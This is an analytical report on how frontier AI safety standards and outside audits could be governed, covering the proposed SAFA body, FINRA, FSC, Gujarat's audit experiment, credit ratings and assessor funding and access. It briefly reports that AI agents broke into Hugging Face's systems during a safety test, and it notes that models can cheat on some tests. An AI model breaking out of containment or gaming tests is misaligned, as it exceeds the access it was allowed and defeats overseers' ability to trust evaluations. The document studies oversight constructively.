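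The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies now planned to proceed without government oversight and to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

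Nearly everything known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to that one outlet. In 李's account, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. It would also set up a system for accrediting auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. If it did, one organisation founded by three developers would write the standard, apply it and accredit the other assessors who apply it. Separate organisations do those jobs for ISO/IEC 42001.

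The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre, are the possible scientific advisers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that they hadn't formally contacted everyone on the list.

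Barnes and Christiano know the technical problems as well as anybody, but a charter would have to address their ties. METR could be among the first auditors to seek SAFA's approval, and Christiano would be advising on rules for a company whose parent foundation he helps to govern. Nobody on the list works for a consumer organisation or a trade union.

### Who is outside, and who draws the line

李 reports that the first round of assessments would not include Meta or most open-source developers, though they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would choose the benchmarks used to decide this. Hassabis proposed the same thing in July, writing in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* that the body would set and regularly update the thresholds above which a model counts as "Frontier-class".

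The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that exempting smaller developers avoids the accusation of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back competitors. The exemption answers part of the accusation, since a university laboratory won't have to pay for tests it can't afford. But it doesn't give smaller developers a say in the rules. A start-up whose model crosses the threshold in 2028 would be subject to a standard that three of its competitors wrote while it was exempt, and those competitors could also move the threshold. SAFA hasn't settled its membership rules, so it could still give such companies seats before they cross the threshold.

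Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect, according to The Straits Times. As a competitor, Gomez has his own reasons to object, but competitors are also the most likely to notice a clause that only an incumbent can meet. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, ETV Bharat reports. If Meta keeps to that position, even a well-designed SAFA would leave out one of the largest developers.

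The most recent detailed account of SAFA, Stan's of 28 September, describes a plan without stated enforcement powers. The companies have since made other commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House meeting on 3 December with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had all signed a voluntary accord with the administration. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum *internal* standards in place by 31 January 2027. The report doesn't mention SAFA. Unless the companies coordinate, each will write its standard alone, and an auditor hired in December will check it against its own rules.

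OpenAI has helped to found another organisation that could fill part of the gap, the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. It will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Such criteria largely determine how strict a standard is, such as whether "appropriate" testing means ten tests or ten thousand.

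### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

SAFA's founders based their plan on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. FINRA's constitution restrains the industry in ways that SAFA's reported plan does not.

FINRA's rules require the public members of its board to outnumber the industry members, and a public member may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small and medium-sized firms so that the biggest banks can't take them all. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, can alter the rules itself and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so firms can't avoid this oversight by resigning. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling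 a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Even so, a public majority is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which the interests of the public members change over time until the board no longer concentrates on the public's priorities. This is hard to detect by counting seats. An AI body would be especially exposed because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

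FINRA's record is also mixed. Kahn collects complaints from Senator Elizabeth Warren, whistleblowers and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. SLCG, an economic consultancy, looked at a power FINRA had gained to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label from public records alone. SLCG may have an interest in finding fault, because it advises law firms that work on securities disputes, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG did not. But the gap is large for an organisation with a public majority and a federal supervisor, and an AI body with neither has no obvious reason to be stricter.

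SAFA couldn't simply add a supervisor later. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, according to Kahn, and its expertise is in securities. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that the centre has the resources to test frontier models, 李 reports. They are probably right, but the centre's weakness also means that nobody in government is well placed to correct SAFA if it sets its standards too low.

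### Equal votes for opposing interests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has certified forests and wood products since the 1990s, uses its voting rules to limit industry influence. Its members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes whatever its size, so industry would not gain a larger share if more timber companies joined. Each chamber also divides its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so loggers and environmentalists can block each other's proposals. Under such a rule, the 55% of JTC 21's members who work for companies and consultancies would have about a third of the votes and would need the consent of the other two groups to pass anything.

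FSC's written standard seems stricter where its environmental and social members would want it to be. In their 2011 paper, *Comparing Sustainable Forest Management Certifications Standards*, Clark and Kozar reviewed 35 comparisons of FSC with two North American schemes closer to industry. FSC did best on ecological and social criteria, while the other schemes did better on keeping forests productive and forestry profitable. This is what one would expect if members write rules about what they care about. But most of the comparisons looked at the wording of the standards, and only one used data collected in forests.

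Research in forests is less consistent. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched Indonesian villages near certified logging areas with similar villages elsewhere and estimated that FSC certification had reduced deforestation by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) used a similar approach in Mexico and found no significant effect on deforestation. In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set camera traps in seven FSC-certified logging areas and seven uncertified ones, and recorded considerably more large mammals in the certified areas, though these may have been in better condition to begin with. Equal chambers appear to have produced a stricter standard and, in some places, better forestry. But they could not ensure that every certifier applied the standard equally well, and Greenpeace International left FSC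 in 2018 over uneven results.

The balance also led industry groups and forest owners who disliked FSC's terms to set up or back schemes of their own. The largest, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), began in 1999 and covers considerably more forest than FSC does. When certification is voluntary, an industry that loses a vote can leave and found a more lenient body, and buyers then have to tell the green labels apart. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same if they found someone else's AI standard too demanding. They could hardly do so if the law required approval from a specific body.

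### Knowledge and votes

Developers have a good claim to a place in the process because they know how their models work, which tests a model can cheat on and where earlier safeguards failed. Without them, a committee might write a requirement that no test can check, or one that a developer can satisfy just by filling in a form. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI adviser of the US standards institute NIST and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, concede that expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated in companies. Funding is another reason to include developers. Hassabis, quoted in The Straits Times, says industry will probably have to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and highly paid staff.

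The opposite worry is that members will write requirements they already meet. If three companies met every requirement on the day they wrote it, their approval would give outsiders no new information. Established companies may also gain from strict rules in areas where they have already spent the money, because the same rules are expensive for newcomers. Hassabis's list of good practices, as quoted by Hindustan Times, includes publishing technical details about models, strong cybersecurity, vetting of key staff and enough resources for safety research. These are all sensible, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say they already do them, and none would by itself stop a release.

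A committee can draw on companies' knowledge without giving them a vote. When the EU needed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. About a thousand participants commented, and the model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory attacked as privileged access. But the chairs wrote the code, and they published it in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Commenting on Hassabis's plan in Kahn's article, Bengio asked for a clear path to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies meet them, both of which a purely voluntary body would lack.

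Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by function. Companies would lend engineers and pay for shared testing tools, but no money from an AI company would go into writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. This looks better than giving every stakeholder a vote on every question, because it uses the companies' knowledge where it is most valuable while keeping their money out of the definitions, where the conflict of interest is worst. But someone else would have to pay for the definitions, and no government or foundation has yet offered to.

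Outsiders will be able to judge SAFA by its first standard as well as its membership, and that standard will be fairly easy to test. During a safety test in 2026, agents from OpenAI, a founding member, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. If SAFA's standard includes a "shall" requirement that developers contain their agents during testing, with a check that an outside assessor can carry out, its founders will have accepted a requirement that one of them recently failed.

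## Independence: who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a developer that did not help write a standard can usually choose who assesses its compliance. The signatories of the White House accord, for example, will each select and pay their own external auditor. Other industries work the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market for outside audits in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly.

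A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor can influence the result without bribery. It can choose an assessor it expects to be lenient, agree a fee too low to pay for thorough work, or replace an assessor that reports faults. Assessors also have an incentive to pass their clients, because failing one may lose them next year's contract, while a wrongful pass harms them only if someone discovers it.

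### Shopping for a pass

Suppose each assessor wrongly passes a failing developer 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that five assessors all refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a failing developer that is free to try five gets a pass about 41% of the time. With two tries the figure is 19%, and with seven it is just over half.

An approval is weaker evidence when a developer can try several assessors, even if each assessor is as strict as before. Suppose each assessor passes a conforming developer 95% of the time and a non-conforming one 10% of the time. If the results are independent and the developer can try up to five assessors, a conforming developer is almost certain to pass at least once, and a non-conforming one has about a 41% chance. The ratio of the two pass rates therefore falls from 9.5 to about 2.4. An outsider who was 20% confident that the developer conforms should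 be 38% confident after an approval, instead of 70%.

A failing developer's chance of passing depends on whether the assessors' errors are independent. If all five run the same test and it misses the same fault, the chance stays at 10% however many the developer tries. But assessors also differ in strictness, and developers can learn which are lenient. If errors are independent but one of the five assessors passes half of all failing developers, the chance of at least one pass rises to 67%, and a developer that knows which assessor it is can avoid the other four fees.

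Shopping for an assessor works only if refusals stay secret. With the same numbers, a failing developer is nearly twice as likely as a conforming one to be refused once and then approved (9% against 4.75%). An outsider who knew about both results should therefore become less confident that the developer conforms, dropping from 80% to about 68%. A public register of every assessment begun, including those the developer abandoned, would remove most of the benefit of trying again.

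In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, where motorists choose who tests their cars. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The pressure to pass a client could be stronger in AI certification, because one developer could provide a large part of an assessor's income, while a single motorist is worth very little to a garage.

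### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat to measure how much such incentives distort audits. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

The court had set several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor caught reporting falsely could lose its licence. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

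The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Under the reform, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges re-checked 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

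Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false report would attract little attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
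|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The 29% is a share of all readings, including those from clean plants. Re-checks put only 44% of readings over the limit, so auditors under the old system passed about 65% of the readings they should have failed, assuming they rarely reported a clean reading as dirty. The same calculation gives about 14% under the reform. These rates are for single readings, not whole plants, but they are a rare measurement of how often paid assessors wrongly pass something. Someone who thought a reading equally likely to be clean or dirty should have been about 61% confident it was clean after an auditor passed it under the old system, and about 88% confident under the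 new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reform, so more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. These auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, which also counts against the view that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. Duflo and colleagues attribute that view to the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors.

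About six months after the last audits, plants under the reform were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings under the old system, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report.

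### What Gujarat can't separate

The plants under the reform got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, then accuracy pay in the second year, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. A higher fee without re-checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. Re-checks without random assignment would still leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient.

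There is also some non-randomised evidence. Reported pollution at plants under the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent re-check, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

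Advocates of AI auditing who cite Gujarat in support of pooled funding are therefore claiming more than the experiment can show. The experiment's pool was also unusual because it held money raised for the study, not contributions from the plants. When Gujarat reformed its system statewide in 2015, plants still paid, but at a fixed price, and software assigned their auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice. The new rules also required that auditors' work be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

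Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution is also much easier to re-check than the safety of an AI model, because a second laboratory can sample the same chimney and apply the same limit.

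### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, provide evidence on the effect of payment alone. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead. The two largest switched at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds with large expected fees or weak credit, where S&P had the most to gain from being generous. This is good evidence that the payer influences the grade, although it doesn't show which grades were more accurate.

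The consequences were much worse when agencies rated securities made from bundles of mortgages. A few large banks supplied much of the agencies' business, and a bank that disliked a provisional rating could change the bundle or approach another agency. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Leniency can't explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

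Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests mattered as well. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts cut into slices of different risk. They found that the staff who monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who issued them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

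Competition between rating agencies does not reliably solve the problem. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that where Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings to corporate bonds, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) concluded that differences between industries explained this link. In the market for rating insurance companies, competition seems to have helped. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated, it set stricter requirements for an equivalent grade. Insurers that were better than average for their existing grade then sought a second rating from S&P to prove it.

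Competition from a new agency that investors pay can also put pressure on other rating agencies. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more informative after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began rating the same companies. The effect of competition seems to depend on whose approval the competitors need. If AI assessors compete mainly for developers' contracts, they are in the same position as the agencies that rated mortgage bundles.

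### What makes factory auditors report more

Large clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check hours, wages and safety against a code of conduct. These audits are more like certification than bond ratings are. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of them by one auditing company. The auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the whole team was male.

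More reported violations do not necessarily mean a more accurate audit, and nobody re-checked these factories the way the colleges re-checked those in Gujarat. Brands may also prefer to pay for the audit when they already distrust a supplier. But the finding on payment agrees with the evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings. The other findings concern the auditors themselves rather than who pays them, and a firm could be financially independent of its client and still send the same friendly auditor back every year.

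### Rules that leave the choice with the developer

The non-profit AVERI led a paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the organisation as a think tank that tries to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". He and his colleagues recommend rules for an auditor that the developer still hires. Most of these rules come from financial auditing, and each leaves a gap.

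A ban on fees that depend on the result is the easiest rule to write. It prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but not from withholding next year's contract after a failure, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The credit rating agencies agreed to a similar change in 2008, after an investigation by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. They would charge banks upfront for their work, whether or not the banks used their ratings, but banks could still choose another agency's rating.

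A cap on the share of revenue an assessor earns from any one client limits how much income it can lose when a contract ends. Financial auditors typically set the cap at 10% or 15% of the audit firm's annual fees. But an assessor whose only clients are frontier developers would need at least seven of them, paying equal fees, to keep each below 15%. Few assessors could find that many, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. An assessor could also meet the cap by taking on other work, such as work for companies that use AI but don't build it.

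Consulting for a client can also compromise an assessor's independence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. An auditor may avoid disputing a client's accounts to protect its income from other services. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting. In AI, the boundary is difficult to draw because evaluators often help developers design the tests and safeguards that someone must later assess.

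Rules on share ownership are hard to apply because there are few experts, and many of them own part of a developer. Several developers are private companies, so former employees can't always sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. Lead auditors might still own some of the company through an index fund. This is a reasonable compromise, but a specialist with valuable shares could do most of the technical work under a lead auditor who has none.

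Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, have the same difficulty. A two-year wait would give auditors less reason to hope for a job offer from the developer, but it would exclude the people with the most recent knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors and disclosing the exception.

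The evaluators have adopted some of these rules themselves. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, bans payment that depends on results. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and calls for them to be free to choose their methods and criteria. AEF-1 makes it harder for developers to dictate terms, because they can no longer claim that no recognised terms exist. But the members wrote the rules for their own work, and a developer that dislikes the rules can hire an evaluator outside the forum.

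Disclosing a conflict of interest also protects people less than it seems to. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports laboratory experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A statement in an evaluation report that the developer paid for the work helps a careful reader, but a customer who sees only the approval would not see it.

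In a letter described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators call for evaluators to have full editorial control, and suggest that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If a developer needed approval from two independent assessors, each of which wrongly passes 10% of failing developers, only 1% of failing developers would get both approvals. Adding a second assessor would therefore make a wrongful pass less likely, whereas it makes one more likely when a developer can shop around for a single approval. This holds only if both results count and the developer hasn't picked the two most lenient assessors.

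### Taking the choice away

Appendix G of Brundage and colleagues' paper lists alternatives to payment by the assessed company. Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay, or the money could come from an industry-wide levy. The paper doesn't recommend one, because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, developers hire the auditors themselves, and the deadline for doing so is also in December 2026.

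Insurers have the clearest interest in accuracy because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Fire insurers, for example, backed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the United States in the 1890s. But an AI insurer loses only what its policy covers. If its liability stops at $500 million, it would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between them. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this option.

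It would also be better for business customers to pay assessors than for developers to do so, if the evidence from factory audits carries over. But getting any customer to pay would be difficult. If one hospital commissioned an expensive audit of a model, every other hospital using that model would benefit, so each would prefer that another paid. Rating agencies had this problem when investors paid them. A common explanation for why they started charging borrowers instead is that the spread of photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying.

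A pooled fund avoids this by having developers pay into it together. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute too. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooling.

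When developers pay assessors through a shared fund, an assessor's fee no longer depends on the one developer it assesses, but it still depends on the industry. The contributors could agree that the fund should hire undemanding assessors, or cut their contributions after a year of harsh assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice to manage the fund for long, since only developers can be members. Developers would have less influence over a compulsory levy that an independent office collected and spent, but that would need a law.

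If developers still choose their assessor, a pool does little to stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Gujarat addressed this by assigning auditors at random, and the United States nearly tried something similar for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The largest agencies stood to lose the most business under this plan. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with a requirement that the SEC study the idea, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

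Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because assessors aren't interchangeable. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation. A lottery would achieve little if only three organisations qualified, or if the winner had no expertise in the risk concerned. An independent office could instead choose an assessor for each risk and keep it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. The office would then need to rotate the assessor's individual staff, given what Short, Toffel and Hugill found about returning auditors.

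### How AI evaluators are funded

AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR is among the stricter organisations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as part of what keeps the organisation's evaluations trustworthy.

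METR has tightened these rules over time. In a post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, along with the free use of models that developers still give METR. In some cases this covers general research as well as particular evaluations, and METR still describes the amount as "significant". A developer that has never paid METR could still withdraw this support.

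Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, also relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. A grant that large frees Epoch from needing developers' money but makes it depend heavily on one donor. Epoch has also taken money from the developer OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Epoch disclosed this publicly only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for the test had not known about the funding, and Epoch later said it should have been more open. The score may have been fair, but outsiders had been judging it without information they needed about who funded the test.

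Philanthropy lets a few organisations assess AI models without taking developers' money, but it would be a fragile basis for certifying a whole industry because donors may lose interest. An evaluator that relies on donors worried about catastrophe may also be reluctant to report that a model is harmless. This bias would run in the opposite direction from a developer's, and outsiders should allow for both.

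### Access, jobs and friendships

Even an assessor that takes no fee needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, although METR and others can study public models without permission. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't identify them or give an example of a withheld finding. Her remark is still evidence of the pressure, because evaluators have little reason to invent something that makes their own work look less reliable.

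A legal right of access would protect assessors from developer pressure more than any change in funding, because a developer that must admit assessors has less to threaten them with. The developer can still be slow or unhelpful.

Assessors and developers also recruit from the same small group of people, and developers pay much more. Barnes said that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies has made it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator may therefore be writing about a future employer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not inflate the ratings of other companies. A rule about the agency's fees would not have prevented this, because the benefit went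 to the analyst.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. Many people in AI safety studied together, worked at the same organisations or share friends, and embedded evaluators will now also share an office with the people they assess. Personal and financial ties can also overlap. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. An organisation can therefore truthfully report no income from Anthropic and still have a major donor with reasons to care how Anthropic is judged, though these ties don't show that any grant came with conditions.

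### Certifiers that also publish standards

The British Standards Institution, Britain's national standards body, has a different kind of conflict because it publishes standards and also sells training and certification against them. It therefore earns more when many companies want a certificate. A very demanding standard would put off customers, and a vague one would create demand for courses explaining it.

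Some safeguards limit BSI's conflict of interest, but they don't prevent BSI from favouring standards that are easy to sell. Committees of outside experts write the standards, other certifiers compete to certify against them, and international rules forbid certifiers of management systems from consulting on the systems they certify. BSI's conflict is also milder than that of a certifier whose income depends on one client.

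Underwriters Laboratories has separated the two activities further. A non-profit now develops its standards, while UL Solutions, a publicly traded company, sells testing and certification. SAFA's founders could do the same if they decide their standards body should also test models.

### When reputation disciplines a paid assessor

Assessors paid by the companies they judge usually argue that leniency would hurt their own business. Their approval is worth buying only while people trust it, so one scandal could cost them far more than any client pays. The fate of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, supports this argument. The firm lost its clients and practically ceased to exist in 2002, after Enron collapsed and the firm was indicted for destroying documents.

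*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by Duflo and colleagues, found some evidence that even in Gujarat's poorly functioning audit market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A clean plant, for example, might pay extra for a report that the regulator would believe. But auditors in that market still reported false readings on a large scale, so the higher fees were too small to keep most of them honest.

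Reputation can keep an assessor honest only if somebody discovers its mistakes and traces them to it, and if the future business it would lose is worth more than the current client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that concentrated markets help, because a large auditor has more to lose, but they add that recent American history shows even very concentrated markets can fail without regulatory oversight. Moody's and S&P had famous names and few rivals, and a model in *Rating the Raters?* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows why that may not have been enough. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. As mortgage securities became more profitable, the agencies had more reason to sacrifice the reputation they had built on simpler bonds.

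Frontier AI satisfies these conditions poorly. An assessor that wrongly approves a model may never be found out if the model causes no serious accident, and after an accident the developer can argue that it changed the model after the assessment. A few developers also control most of the assessment work. Concern for their reputation should discipline assessors better where failures are frequent and easy to trace, such as when a coding assistant leaks passwords. For rare and catastrophic risks, outsiders would need something like Gujarat's unannounced re-checks, which exposed inaccurate auditors without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

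## Confidentiality: what the assessor may see and publish

Much of the evidence about an AI model's safety is in training records, monitoring logs and unreleased models on the developer's computers. An assessor usually has to promise secrecy to see it.

An assessor's access to a developer's information is separate from its right to publish what it learns. Wide access makes the assessor's conclusions more accurate, but outsiders will hear about an unfavorable conclusion only if the assessor has a right to publish it. Inspectors from the US nuclear industry's own safety body, for example, see almost everything in a power station but publish none of it, while a researcher who tests a public chatbot from home sees very little of the company but is free to publish all of it.

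### Legitimate secrets

Security is the most defensible reason for secrecy, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards against questions about biological weapons would be most useful to someone who wants such a weapon. Another reason is trade secrets. Developers fear that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation.

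Secrecy can also protect candour, because engineers who expect to see their words in a newspaper will say less about near misses. In American aviation, a reporting scheme protects candour without hiding the facts. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes. It removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database.

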